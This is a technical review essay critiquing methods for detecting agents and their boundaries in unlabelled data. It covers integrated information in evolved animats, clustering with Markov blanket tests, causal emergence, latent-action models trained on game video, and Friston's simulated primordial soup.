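The 2021 comparison by Albantakis uses a different task, in which agents follow a path and symbols signal when to turn left or right. In the simplest condition, two symbols have fixed meanings. The other two conditions use two and four symbols whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the agent has to work them out. Out of 50 runs per condition, all 50 produced an agent that completed every path in the simplest condition, compared with 31 with two changing symbols and 16 with four. All 97 of these agents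 also completed two new paths.

| Measure | Result among the 97 agents |
|---|---|
| Autonomy from recordings, m = 4 | about 0 bits with fixed symbols and 1 bit with changing ones; little variation within a condition |
| Causal autonomy, m = 4 | higher with changing symbols, but with substantial variation within each condition |
| Hidden units' share in causing moves | large variation within each condition; no correlation with the other autonomy measures |
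| Integrated information | zero by definition without loops between hidden units; otherwise dependent on the particular brain |

Albantakis also calculated the mutual information between sensors and motors, which cannot distinguish agents that behave identically. The recorded autonomy score also mostly reflects the task. She thinks the score's 1 bit is probably the memory of what the symbols mean and might disappear with a longer history, as the 2 bits of *swap* do.

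The measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. One brain from the simplest condition has zero integrated information and a low causal autonomy score, but its hidden units have a large share in causing its moves. In another brain, the hidden units have a small share, but the causal autonomy score is intermediate. Albantakis concludes that autonomy has several aspects: determining one's own states, being separate from the environment, and causing one's own actions. This is plausible, but it makes the measures hard to test. If two measures give conflicting results for a brain, both can be accurate for different aspects, and the study has no independent score for any aspect.

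Knowing the task isn't enough to know how an agent behaves, either. Two of the 16 successful agents in the condition with four symbols weren't connected to the symbol sensors, so they must have found their way without using the symbols. Since the successful agents used different strategies, variation within a condition reflects differences in behaviour as well as wiring.

### Whether the wiring should count

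If the designer's label is the ground truth, integrated information does badly on the 13 perfect block-catchers. It detects no agent in seven of them. In the other six, it picks out only hidden units, because the sensors receive no signals from the rest of the brain and the motors send none back. Albantakis would reply that the label is wrong, since the designer drew the boundary around the eight units by hand. Juel and colleagues likewise say that a serious definition of an agent needs a way to find the agent's boundary.

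The best reason to look at the wiring is that it can distinguish one system from two. In the harbour example, the detector merged two ferries because they kept the same timetable. If neither ferry influences the other, partitioning the system between them loses no information, and a measure like Φ should treat them as separate. Behaviour alone may not distinguish them as long as the timetable stays the same.

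Wiring may also affect how well a system copes with change. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, took perfectly adapted animats of both kinds and added blocks of new sizes to their world. Albantakis cites this work as evidence that integrated brains have an evolutionary advantage in complex, changing environments. In the 2014 experiments, the hardest game required animats to catch sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, and all eight animats that got more than 90% of blocks right had integrated brains. However, the program allowed them only four hidden units, and a brain without integration could solve any of these tasks given enough units and time. Integration may therefore be an efficient way to build a capable animat, but that doesn't make it part of what agency is. An advantage in new environments is also a difference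 in behaviour, so a behavioural detector could find it by changing the environment.

The main objection is the unfolding argument, which comes from the debate about consciousness. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) summarises it, a network without feedback, and with a Φ of zero, can perfectly imitate the behaviour of any network with feedback. No behavioural experiment could then show that Φ tracks consciousness. The same reasoning applies to agency if Φ is meant to measure it. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) goes further by constructing a network without feedback whose internal states follow one another in the same pattern as the original's. Defenders of the theory accept that such networks exist. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents three networks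 with equivalent behaviour and overall dynamics but different internal causes, and holds that they are not the same even though they do the same things. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), critics have challenged the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare a network of four noisy units that has an integrated information of 0.28 bits with a chain that has none. Both respond to inputs in the same way after a fixed delay, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can separate them. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. An experimenter with access to the inside can therefore establish the difference in wiring, but no recording can establish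 that the integrated network is more of an agent, because that depends on how agency is defined.

He and colleagues also found that, in one of their networks, an arbitrarily small reduction in the reliability of a single unit lowers integrated information from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. If integrated information measured agency directly, the network would lose most of its agency through a change too small to notice in its behaviour.

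Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, neither kind of animat would be an agent, though the evolutionary process that produced them might be one. An evolved brain is fixed for life, so if someone reversed the motors, both kinds would keep following their old rules and miss the blocks. MacDermott and colleagues' score could be high for both kinds, while Φ would differ between them. All three results are consistent with the complete wiring and the selection rule, which the experimenter knows.

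The comparison between the two perfect brains also lacks a negative control. Both evolved to catch blocks, so it can't show whether integrated information is related to pursuing a goal. Random networks could serve as the control, but He and colleagues found states with positive integrated information in those too, although nobody had selected them for any task. Albantakis can accept this because she treats integration as necessary but not sufficient. But a detector that reported an agent wherever it found integration would give false positives on such networks.

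## Simple controllers found by clustering unlabelled variables

The designer of the animats drew a boundary around their eight units before anyone measured autonomy or integration. In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke, a software architect who runs the German nonprofit aintelope, published Unsupervised Agent Discovery, a method meant to find such boundaries from a table of numbers without headings, like the harbour log. Zarncke leaves out the headings because a label such as "player1_position" assumes there is a player.

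The test data come from a simulation in which a chosen number of simple controllers share a simplified environment. Each controller is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The simulation logs all the controllers' variables at every step. The code determines which variables belong to which controller, so it provides good ground truth for the grouping. However, the controllers are agents only in the sense that the designer labelled them so. Kenton and colleagues would probably not count them as agents because their rules never change, just as they don't count an installed thermostat.

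### From a table to a list of agents

The method has five steps.

1. Remove variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters. The program computes the mutual information between variables, starts with every variable on its own, and keeps joining the two most closely related clusters until N are left.
3. Test whether each cluster has an approximate Markov blanket.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and return to step 2.
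5. Sort each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything outside the cluster as external.

The blanket condition concerns what happens from one step to the next. With a prime for the value at the next step, it is

p(inside′, outside′ | inside, sensory, active) = p(inside′ | inside, sensory, active) × p(outside′ | inside, sensory, active)

In other words, if we know the cluster's current variables, learning what happens outside at the next step doesn't help us predict what happens inside. Zarncke doesn't expect this to hold exactly, because an agent with a perfectly tight boundary couldn't learn or cooperate, so the test allows a small amount of conditional mutual information, ε, between the next states inside and outside the cluster.

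Clustering cuts the number of groupings to test for the sixteen harbour columns from more than ten billion to at most sixteen, one for each N. But the method forms each new grouping by joining two clusters from the previous one, so it can't later separate two variables that it joined by mistake.

Pairwise mutual information can also miss variables that are related only in combination. In the *swap* network with a random sensor, A and B together determine the motor, but no unit gives any information about any other unit at the same step. A graph of pairwise mutual information at a single step would therefore have no links.

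### Two heaters and a charging cable

Suppose two heaters stand in separate rooms. Each has a thermometer that reads cold or warm at random, a battery that is charged or empty, and a switch that is on if the thermometer reads cold and the battery is charged. The thermometer is sensory, the switch is active and the battery is internal. A charge lasts one step, and each battery has its own cable, which charges it at random half the time.

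The blanket condition holds exactly here. Whatever the first heater's current state, the probability that both batteries will be charged at the next step is 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. The clustering also works. Each switch shares 0.31 bits of information with its own thermometer, 0.31 bits with its own battery and none with the other heater, so the method finds two groups of three columns.

The heaters now share one cable. In some steps the cable can charge only one battery, chosen at random, and in all others it works like two separate cables. The table gives the conditional mutual information between one heater's next internal state and the other heater's next state.

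| Steps in which the cable charges only one battery | Conditional mutual information | Test with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | passes |
| 10% | 0.007 bits | passes |
| 50% | 0.19 bits | fails |
| All | 1 bit | fails |

When the test fails with two clusters, the method tries a single cluster containing all six columns. The test can't fail then, because no columns are left outside the cluster, so the method reports one agent with two thermometers and two switches.

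A larger ε would fix the third case if the clustering has grouped the columns correctly, but it would not fix the last one. If the cable always charges exactly one battery, the two battery columns are always opposite and share 1 bit, more than any other pair in the table. The clustering therefore joins them first, which removes the correct grouping from the candidates.

### What went wrong in the simulation

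Zarncke reports that the algorithm quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. Zarncke thinks this makes sense because such agents aren't causally independent, but also suggests that an effective agent's boundary lies where the agent can have a useful policy from inputs to outputs, even if the boundary leaks there. By that standard, the two heaters are separate agents. In the log, each heater's switch shares 0.31 bits with its own thermometer and none with the other heater's thermometer, even when the heaters always compete for charge.

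The method also treated agents that behaved identically as a single agent. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels that stand in different places but respond identically to the sun. The blanket condition does little to separate them. If a panel's next internal state follows exactly from its current variables, the condition holds both for one panel and for all of them together, so the merge probably comes from the clustering. An experimenter could not tell from any recording which reading belongs to which panel, and would have to shade one of them to find out.

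Zarncke found this result counterintuitive at first and then accepted it. But the simulation's designer chose the number of controllers, so a method that returns one controller from a run with five has merged them. Calling the merge correct because it meets the blanket condition replaces the ground truth with the criterion under test. Accepting the merge is reasonable for exact copies, which no method can tell apart by observation. It is less reasonable for agents that share a resource, because the data may well be enough to separate them.

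The method also needs a lot of data, even for simple agents. If we estimate the conditional mutual information between the two heaters' batteries from counts over 100 steps, the estimate will average about 0.03 bits even when the batteries are independent, so the test would sometimes fail by chance. With 1,000 steps the average falls to about 0.003 bits. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the agent. A ferry with four columns of ten values each has 10,000 possible states, as many as there are steps in the harbour log.

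This problem is worst for variables that rarely change, which Zarncke found the method tends to misclassify. An emergency cut-out that trips once in a thousand steps has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so putting it in the wrong cluster would barely affect a test with a tolerance of 0.05.

Zarncke then rewrote the controllers to avoid rare changes, so that the method could usefully classify all their variables. This is a sensible way to get a prototype working, but it weakens the test because the simulated world was changed to suit the detector. Success with the new controllers shows only that the method can sort variables that change often. The results with the old controllers are better evidence of how it would perform on a system that nobody had adjusted for it. A more informative experiment would vary how often the variables change and report the errors at each rate. The code is public, so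 others could do this too. Zarncke describes the failures but doesn't give counts of hits, merges or misclassified variables.

In real controllers, the variables that seldom change are often the important ones. A thermostat's set temperature is the closest thing it has to a goal, but the setting may stay the same for months, in which case the method's first step would delete it from the table.

### Boundaries without goals

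The implementation reports any cluster that passes the blanket test as an agent, and Zarncke describes no negative controls. The harbour's buoy would probably pass, since its height and tilt vary together and it is about as separate from the ferries as they are from each other. Blankets are also common. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define a version based on whatever in each part affects the other's future, and show that every random process with two parts has one. How useful this blanket is for describing perception and action depends on how much information the two parts integrate.

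Zarncke proposes further measures that could tell a ferry from a buoy but has not implemented them. One would identify memory. An internal variable m counts as memory if its value k steps ago helps to predict the agent's next internal state when the agent's other current variables are known:

Δm(k) = mutual information between m at step t − k and the internal state at step t + 1, given all the agent's variables at step t except m

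Zarncke warns that a variable can score well here merely because it changes slowly. For example, the cluttered top shelf of a cupboard would look like a memory of last year because it has hardly changed since then.

Zarncke proposes inferring goals by inverse reinforcement learning, which selects the utility function that makes the recorded actions most probable, after weighting each candidate by its prior plausibility. Zarncke concedes that people often find these weights arbitrary, but replies that natural forces tend to favour simple policies. No such forces act on controllers written by hand for a simulation. Testing goal inference would also require controllers with a deliberately built-in goal, which a simple state machine may not have.

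Zarncke's later essay, *Is the Invisible Hand an agent?* (2026), uses different criteria, including whether a system responds to different interventions in different, structured ways and whether it recovers after a disruption. Interventions would help with the solar panels. Recovery is a less reliable sign, because a buoy pushed under water also comes back up. The essay applies the criteria to markets, but it includes no simulation and reaches no verdict. Foresight Institute's project page from the same year, *Gunnar Zarncke*, still describes the aim as developing a method that finds agents without assuming them in advance.

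### Choosing a scale by causal emergence

Whether two heaters on one cable count as two agents or one could depend on scale. The clustering method decides by trying smaller values of N until the test passes. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, an unreviewed working draft dated 27 February 2026, proposes looking for the scale at which causes and effects are most tightly linked.

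The idea comes from work on causal emergence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that a coarse model of a system can carry more information about its causes and effects than a complete one. The measure is effective information. The experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and calculates the mutual information between that state and the next:

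EI = H(next state) − H(next state | current state)

A system shows causal emergence if EI rises when we merge some of its states. Suppose a tug is either at one of three berths or in dry dock. At every step, a tug at a berth picks one of the three berths at random, possibly the same one, while a tug in dry dock stays there. With all four states, EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If we merge the berths into one state, "at a berth", the next state is always certain and EI is 1 bit. Merging adds 0.19 bits because it leaves out the random choice of berth, which has no effect on later steps.

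The draft's procedure calculates EI for many such mergers and picks the one with the highest EI. At that scale, it looks for the simplest network of message-passing parts that reproduces the system's behaviour. It proposes clusters with many internal links and few external ones as agents, and treats the gaps between them as their Markov blankets.

The draft contains no simulations or data. One of its diagrams shows three scales with 0.8, 1.4 and 2.1 bits, but the system they describe is not identified. Another gives a complete four-state system, so we can calculate its EI. This system always alternates between the pair of states 1 and 3 and the pair 2 and 4. Its probabilities give an EI of 1.23 bits for the four separate states. Merging each pair into one state makes the alternation perfectly regular but lowers EI to 1 bit, the maximum for two states. Every other merger gives an even lower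 EI. The procedure would therefore choose the finest scale, with four separate states, over the two-state scale that captures the regular alternation.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) criticises the older theory for underestimating emergence and for picking only one scale. The new version adds the certainty of effects given their causes to the specificity of effects to their causes. One form of it amounts to dividing EI by the maximum for the number of states. The four-state system then scores 0.62 and the alternation scores 1, so the coarse scale scores higher. Hoel also credits each scale with what it adds instead of choosing a single best one. That would suit agents better, because a ferry company and its ferries may both be agents. The draft cites the new version but uses the old measure.

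A more basic difficulty is that merging states isn't the same as grouping variables. "At a berth" and "in dry dock" are two states of one tug, so they never occur at the same time and can't exchange messages. Getting from states to parts requires knowing which variables make up each state, and the draft doesn't explain how to recover those variables from the transition probabilities alone. The probability table also becomes enormous, because sixteen columns with two values each have 65,536 joint states, which require about 4.3 billion entries.

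Hallgren, in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, gives a more concrete method for finding the boundaries. It links variables by their mutual information and divides them into two groups so that the links between the groups have the smallest possible total. The example is a cell with three internal variables, two in the membrane and three outside, and the paper gives no source for the numbers. The minimum cut groups the membrane with the inside and crosses links totalling 2.0 bits, compared with 2.4 when the membrane is grouped with the outside. (The paper gives 1.8 and 2.2 because it leaves one link out of each sum.) But the cut doesn't identify the blanket, because the links it crosses have ends in both groups, so Hallgren needs to know which variables belong to the membrane. In the *swap* network, no pair of units is linked at a single step, so the total for every cut would be zero.

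The draft claims that the best scale and the natural blankets coincide in systems under selection pressure. It argues that selection favours systems that determine their own futures, which requires parts that predict each other well and a boundary that lets little information through. The lighthouse lamp has both properties, since its clockwork determines its future and the sea doesn't affect it, yet it isn't an agent. Hand-written controllers can't test the claim because nothing selected them. The evolved block-catchers could test it, since a brain of eight binary units has only 256 states and its wiring is fully known.

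## Agents found in video-game pixels

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangular enclosure. Viewers typically described the large triangle as bullying or chasing the smaller shapes, which they took to be hiding or escaping. Most people see the walls as mere objects. Muppidi (2025) starts from this film in a Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, and tries to build a neural network that learns to perceive agents from raw images.

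The film can't serve as a test with a known answer. Its shapes, like the steered triangle in the gridworld, had no goals of their own, and human viewers sometimes see agency where there is none. Muppidi describes the "wolfpack effect", in which people see intention in randomly moving shapes as long as the shapes all keep pointing at the same target. A video game is a better test because a program chooses the agents' moves and can record them.

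### From pixels to hidden actions

Zarncke's clustering method starts from a table with one variable per column. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, but none of them belongs permanently to any entity, because a moving agent leaves some pixels and enters others. Muppidi's five-part model, Variational Agent Discovery, therefore has to find the entities before it can infer anything about them.

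1. A network extracts features from each frame and divides them among a fixed number of slots, which are lists of numbers meant to describe one entity each. The slots compete, so a slot that claims more of a feature leaves less for the others. Each frame's slots start from those of the previous frame, which helps a slot to keep following the same entity.
2. An inverse model compares a slot in two successive frames and gives a probability for each hidden action that could explain the change.
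3. A forward model predicts the slot's next state from its current state and the inferred action.
4. A policy prior gives the probability of each action before the next frame is known.
5. A decoder turns the predicted slots back into an image.

The hidden actions have no names. Action 3 might turn out to mean "right", but nothing in the training tells the model so.

If s is a slot's current state, s′ its next state, a the hidden action and S the current state of all slots, the objective for that slot is

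L_i = E_q[ ln p(s′ | a, S) ] − KL( q(a | s, s′) ‖ p(a | s) )

where q is the inverse model and E_q is the average over the actions it considers possible. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second is a penalty for inferring actions that the policy prior considers unlikely. (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.) In the thesis's own illustration, the inverse model gives "right" a probability of 0.70 and the prior gives it 0.50. With the other four actions included, the penalty is 0.15 nats. If the inverse model were certain of "left", to which the prior gives only 0.15, the penalty would be 1.90 nats. A hidden action is therefore worth inferring only if it improves the prediction by more than it costs.

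The full objective adds up all the slots and includes the error in the predicted image:

L_VAD = λ_recon × L_recon + λ_ELBO × sum over slots of L_i

The two λs are weights. The printed formula adds an error, which training should reduce, to a score, which training should raise, so the program presumably reverses one of the signs.

Muppidi expects this objective to separate entities that follow policies from those that merely obey the dynamics of their environment. But the implementation replaces the policy prior p(a | s), which should represent the policy, with one list of action probabilities that doesn't depend on the state. The list can show that "right" is more common than "left", but it can't represent a policy such as a mouse turning right when the cheese is on the right.

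### Three games and a trained read-out

The first game, Minigrid, has one agent, a red triangle that takes the shortest route to an object on a 10-by-10 grid. The object is a green box in training and a red key in the transfer test. In Overcooked, two agents cook onions and serve them in a kitchen, which Muppidi flips vertically for the transfer test. In the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, two red circles spread out to cover landmarks without colliding, and the transfer test adds a third circle and a third landmark. All the agents follow optimal policies.

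The model trains on images alone. To score it, Muppidi trained probes to predict the true actions and goals from the slots, and measured how often the probes were right. The main baseline is SAVi, an existing model that also divides video into slots but has no hidden actions. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over 15 random seeds. For the particle game, the "familiar" columns average the results for the two original agents, and the "new" columns give the results for the third.

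| What the probe predicts | Chance | SAVi, familiar | SAVi, new | Muppidi's model, familiar | Muppidi's model, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, action | 25 | 80 | 46 | 93 | 79 |
| Minigrid, goal | 25 | 82 | 51 | 95 | 83 |
| Overcooked, first agent's action | 20 | 69 | 50 | 81 | 72 |
| Overcooked, second agent's action | 20 | 68 | 48 | 80 | 70 |
| Particle game, action | 20 | 65 | 48 | 82 | 76 |
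| Particle game, goal | 33 | 74.5 | 58 | 86.5 | 84 |

The thesis's headline figure, an advantage of up to 33%, is in percentage points, since it is the difference between 79 and 46 in the first row. Muppidi's model is ahead in every row, and its lead is always larger in the new situation. Since both models use slots, this is decent evidence that training with hidden actions makes the slots more informative about what agents do.

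The comparison with chance is less reliable. Muppidi ranks the slots by accuracy at each time step and then averages by rank, and the figures appear to describe the best slots. If four slots each led to an independent random guess, picking the best one at every step would give 68% accuracy. SAVi's 46% suggests that the actual selection inflated accuracy less than that, but 25% is still too low a baseline. Even a probe that always guessed the most common move would probably exceed it.

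The Minigrid goal results are also puzzling. If the agent always pursues the green box in the familiar condition, a probe that always answered "green box" would be right every time, so 95% accuracy would be unimpressive. A probe never trained with "red key" as a correct answer couldn't give that answer 83% of the time in the new condition. Either the training data included the key, or the four possible answers weren't types of object, but the thesis doesn't specify which.

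In the particle game, the ground truth is weaker for goals than for actions. The game rewards the whole team for having an agent near each landmark but doesn't assign landmarks to individual agents. The label for an agent's target must therefore come from the policy's inner workings or from someone's interpretation of the agent's path.

Muppidi also doesn't report how often the inverse model correctly inferred the agent's hidden actions, although the simulator recorded both the frames and the actions.

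### Predicting a move and detecting an agent

The model has no output that classifies an entity as an agent or a non-agent. In Minigrid, one slot reconstructs the triangle and another reconstructs the goal object, so having its own slot doesn't make something an agent. Muppidi nevertheless concludes that the model clearly separates agents from non-agents, and supports this with pictures of what each slot reconstructs. For a later analysis of the particle game, Muppidi matched slots to agents by looking at 15 episodes, so Muppidi, not the model, identified the agents.

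A probe that predicts actions can't replace an agency-detection method. It needs a list of correct actions, which the simulator has only for the entities that the designer labelled as agents. Predictions about a landmark can't be scored, so the test can't produce a false alarm. Predictability also isn't a sign of agency, since a probe trained on the harbour's clockwork lamp could predict its next turn almost perfectly.

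As Muppidi describes the games, only agents move by themselves. The goal objects and landmarks stay put, and the onions move only when an agent carries them. The closest thing to a negative control is the progress bar on the cooking pot in Overcooked, which presumably fills up by itself. The model put the bar and the pot in the same slot as the blue agent. Muppidi takes this as a sign that the model groups things by their role in behaviour, which may be right, but the grouping would count as a merge in a test of agent detection.

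The research on infants that Muppidi reviews did use such controls. In one experiment, six-month-olds attributed goals to a human hand but not to a mechanical claw that made identical movements. Equivalent controls for the particle game would be a red circle that drifts at constant speed and an agent that looks like a landmark. Instead, the third agent is a red circle like the first two, so its colour and shape would have been enough for the model to recognise it, although Muppidi suggests that the model did so by its behaviour.

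The same doubt applies to some of the numbers in the slots, which take similar values whenever any of the three agents makes the same move. One of them averages between −2.39 and −2.57 in each agent's slot when that agent goes right. Muppidi compares these numbers to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another do so. But a number that simply reflects movement to the right would behave the same way, even for an object that isn't an agent, such as a drifting leaf.

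The model's penalty term measures how much a slot's hidden action has to contribute to the prediction. Used as a detector, it would show how unpredictable an entity is, not whether it has a goal. A wall would score zero, and so would a ball rolling at constant speed if its slot recorded the speed. A ball that went left or right on a coin toss would score about 0.69 nats per step. An agent that always took the only shortest route could also score zero, because a good forward model could predict its next position from the scene without any hidden action. The detector would therefore rank the randomly moving ball above the optimal agents in Muppidi's games.

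### The removed obstacle

Muppidi's most interesting test, which doesn't depend on probes, is based on studies by György Gergely and Gergely Csibra in which infants watched an agent jump over an obstacle to reach a goal. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, 12-month-olds looked longer if the agent kept jumping, which suggests they had expected it to go straight.

In Muppidi's version, the model trained only on scenes in which a red ball jumps over a black obstacle to reach a green box. Muppidi then removed the obstacle and had the model generate the next frames. The published frames, for steps 2, 5 and 11, show the ball taking the direct path. Muppidi concludes that the model has separated the goal from the route and captures "rudimentary principles of rational action".

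This would be a real achievement, since the result goes beyond the motion in the training scenes. But the thesis shows one sequence, gives no success rate, and doesn't report what SAVi would have predicted. A rule without a goal, such as "rise if there is something black ahead, and otherwise keep going sideways", might also produce these frames. Orseau and colleagues would call a system that follows such a rule a device. As with the balloon in the gridworld, moving the green box would help distinguish the two explanations.

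The source of the predicted actions is also unclear. The inverse model needs the next frame, which isn't available when the model predicts eleven steps ahead. The policy prior could supply the actions instead, but it gives the same probabilities with or without an obstacle. The model's best result may have come mostly from the forward model, with little contribution from the hidden actions, which were meant to capture agency.

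### Later methods and moving distractors

Other researchers infer hidden actions from unlabelled video mainly to train robots and other controllers, and some have tested their methods on scenes with distractions. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version of these methods and relates it to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. This suggests that the methods could capture a large moving background and miss a small agent. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) proposes dividing the video into slots and keeping those from which a probe can best predict the true actions. This should filter out much of the background, but choosing the slots this way requires using the true actions, which the method is meant to infer.

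Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, argue that video alone offers no principled way to tell an agent's actions from other sources of change. For example, a cart driving right may look the same as a parked cart filmed by a camera turning left. Their method therefore first learns a vocabulary of small local movements from everything that changes in the image, without singling out the agent, and combines these movements into a summary of each transition. A decoder then learns from 32 recordings labeled with the true actions to translate the summaries into actions.

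They tested the method on two simulated running bodies, a cheetah and a walker, in control tasks with added visual distractions. The correct actions were known because trained controllers had produced the videos. The better of the method's two versions decoded these actions with substantially less error than LAPO, an earlier method that compresses each transition into a single summary. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead separate an agent's changing physical state from its constant appearance and from the background. They also report better recovery of actions, both on control tasks with distractions and on six collections of real robot videos.

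These tests are harder than Muppidi's games in one respect, because irrelevant changes in the image can corrupt the inferred actions and lower the score. But the score still doesn't count false alarms. A model could treat a car in the background as a second agent without lowering its score, as long as the decoder could still recover what the cheetah did.

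## Moving boundaries in physical and artificial-life simulations

Muppidi's slots can follow an entity across the screen, but they don't mark the boundary between it and its surroundings. A Markov blanket does, but most methods for finding one assume that it always consists of the same elements. This assumption works for a heater and its switch, but fails for a flame, which moves along a stationary fuse, and for a living cell, which keeps replacing its molecules.

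### A blanket in a simulated soup

In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston made an early attempt to find a Markov blanket in a simulation. His free energy principle holds that the inside of anything with a blanket will appear to infer what goes on outside. To illustrate this, he simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle has a position and three chemical quantities that fluctuate chaotically. Particles influence each other's chemistry only within a distance of one unit, and their chemistry affects whether they attract or repel each other. Friston "closed" a random third of them, so they could no longer influence the chemistry of others.

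After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston drew up a matrix A with an entry of 1 wherever one particle had influenced another at least once in the last 256 seconds. Column i lists the particles that particle i influences. The matrix

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

then links each particle to those it influences, those that influence it, and those that influence the same particles as it does. These are the members of a blanket. A standard calculation on B (finding its principal eigenvector) scores how closely each particle belongs to the most densely connected cluster. Friston defined the eight particles with the highest scores as the inside and used B to find their blanket.

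The eight particles sat close together with the blanket around them, which Friston compares to a cell with a membrane. But his procedure guarantees most of this arrangement. The blanket includes everything that exchanges influence with the inside, so the inside and outside can't be directly linked. Particles influence each other only within one unit of distance, so the blanket has to be nearby. The procedure also selects the eight highest-scoring particles in every soup, so it can't show that a soup contains no cell.

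Friston then tested whether the inside carried information about the outside by measuring how well the chemistry of the eight inner particles predicted the motion of each of the 82 outer ones. He repeated the calculation with the outer motion reversed in time, which removes any real connection. Five of the true scores exceeded the highest reversed score, and Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. That figure treats the highest reversed score as a fixed threshold that each particle has a 1 in 82 chance of exceeding. It also seems to be the probability of six or more successes, since five or more would give 0.0034. But the threshold is the largest of 82 random numbers. If the true and reversed scores came from the same distribution, the five highest of all 164 would be true ones about 3% of the time. Even this estimate assumes that the particles' scores are independent,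 which is doubtful because neighbouring particles jostle each other.

In a last experiment, Friston closed the inner, active or sensory particles. The structure fell apart in each case, while the undamaged one held together for another 512 seconds. He takes this as evidence that the structure maintains itself. However, the particles he had closed at the start had all ended up at the edge of the soup, and no closed particle was an inner particle in any simulation. Closing a particle seems to drive it outwards wherever it starts, which would scatter any cluster, whether or not it had a Markov blanket.

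### Couplings and statistics

Friston identified his blanket from which particles influence which, but a Markov blanket is defined in terms of probabilities. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that a system can have a blanket in one sense but not the other.

Suppose a bell rings or stays silent at random every second, and two lamps each show, one second late, whether it rang. The lamps don't influence each other, so the bell separates them in the wiring diagram. But the lamps always match, and the bell's present state doesn't predict what they show. Given that state, the lamps still share 1 bit of information, so the bell is not a blanket in the statistical sense. Conversely, the two hidden units in the *swap* network influence each other directly, but with a random sensor they are independent at any single step, so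 a statistical test could draw a boundary between them.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) investigated how often the two kinds of blanket coincide. They analysed very simple systems in which perception and action form a loop and every variable responds linearly and weakly to the others. The statistical blanket that the theory requires existed only in a very narrow range of settings, which need a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. Very weak coupling usually preserves the statistical blanket, but they observed direct interactions between inside and outside in such systems. A detector that looks for independence at single moments would therefore miss many real boundaries and report some where inside and outside interact directly.

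Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, dispute part of this critique, especially its treatment of free energy, but say that the debate around it has improved the understanding of what the principle covers. Beck and Ramstead go further and agree that systems with a blanket in their couplings rarely have one in their long-run statistics. They therefore define the blanket over whole histories:

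p(inside history, outside history | blanket history) = p(inside history | blanket history) × p(outside history | blanket history)

This solves the problem with the bell. If we know the bell's whole history, we also know what both lamps show, so seeing one lamp gives us no new information about the other. Zarncke's clustering test would also handle this case, because the bell's present state determines what both lamps will show next.

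Even a correctly identified Markov blanket wouldn't show that the inside infers anything about the outside. Friston's argument that it does infer depends on a lemma, and Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample to that lemma which has a blanket in both senses.

### An agent that goes where its senses lead

A different objection to Markov blankets applies to agents that move. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, published it and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. In a model with one variable for every square of a harbour at every time step, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. Suppose a ferry heads for the north quay in clear weather and the south quay in fog. A boundary around the northern route misses the ferry on foggy days, and a boundary around both routes always includes open water.

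Demski added that watching which way the ferry goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. One could include a variable for "the ferry, wherever it is", but whoever builds that model would have to identify the ferry first. He concluded that attempts to define agents by Markov blankets were bound to fail.

John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. He thought a blanket could be any quantity that makes two parts of the world independent, not just a set of the model's basic variables. An example would be the temperature of the ferry's hull, measured at whichever squares the hull occupies. Demski agreed and added a note to his argument saying it had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. But he cautioned that a quantity defined so freely may lack the causal properties we need to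 speak of an agent's inputs and outputs. Wentworth thought that the simplest account of blankets still lacked something about where the agent is.

### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm estimates from data where a boundary is at each moment. It gives every observed element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, one of three labels at every time step: environment, boundary or object. It also keeps three short lists of numbers, s, b and z, which summarise what the environment, the boundary and the object are doing. These summaries change according to

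next (s, b, z) = M × (s, b, z) + constant + noise

where the matrix M has zeros in the places through which s and z would influence each other directly. Each element's observations depend only on the summary that matches its label. A label can have several roles, so that burnt and unburnt fuse, which look very different, can both belong to the environment.

The method allows an object to exchange matter with its surroundings by letting elements change their labels. An element can't go directly from environment to object or from object to environment, so a molecule that enters a cell must count as boundary for at least one step.

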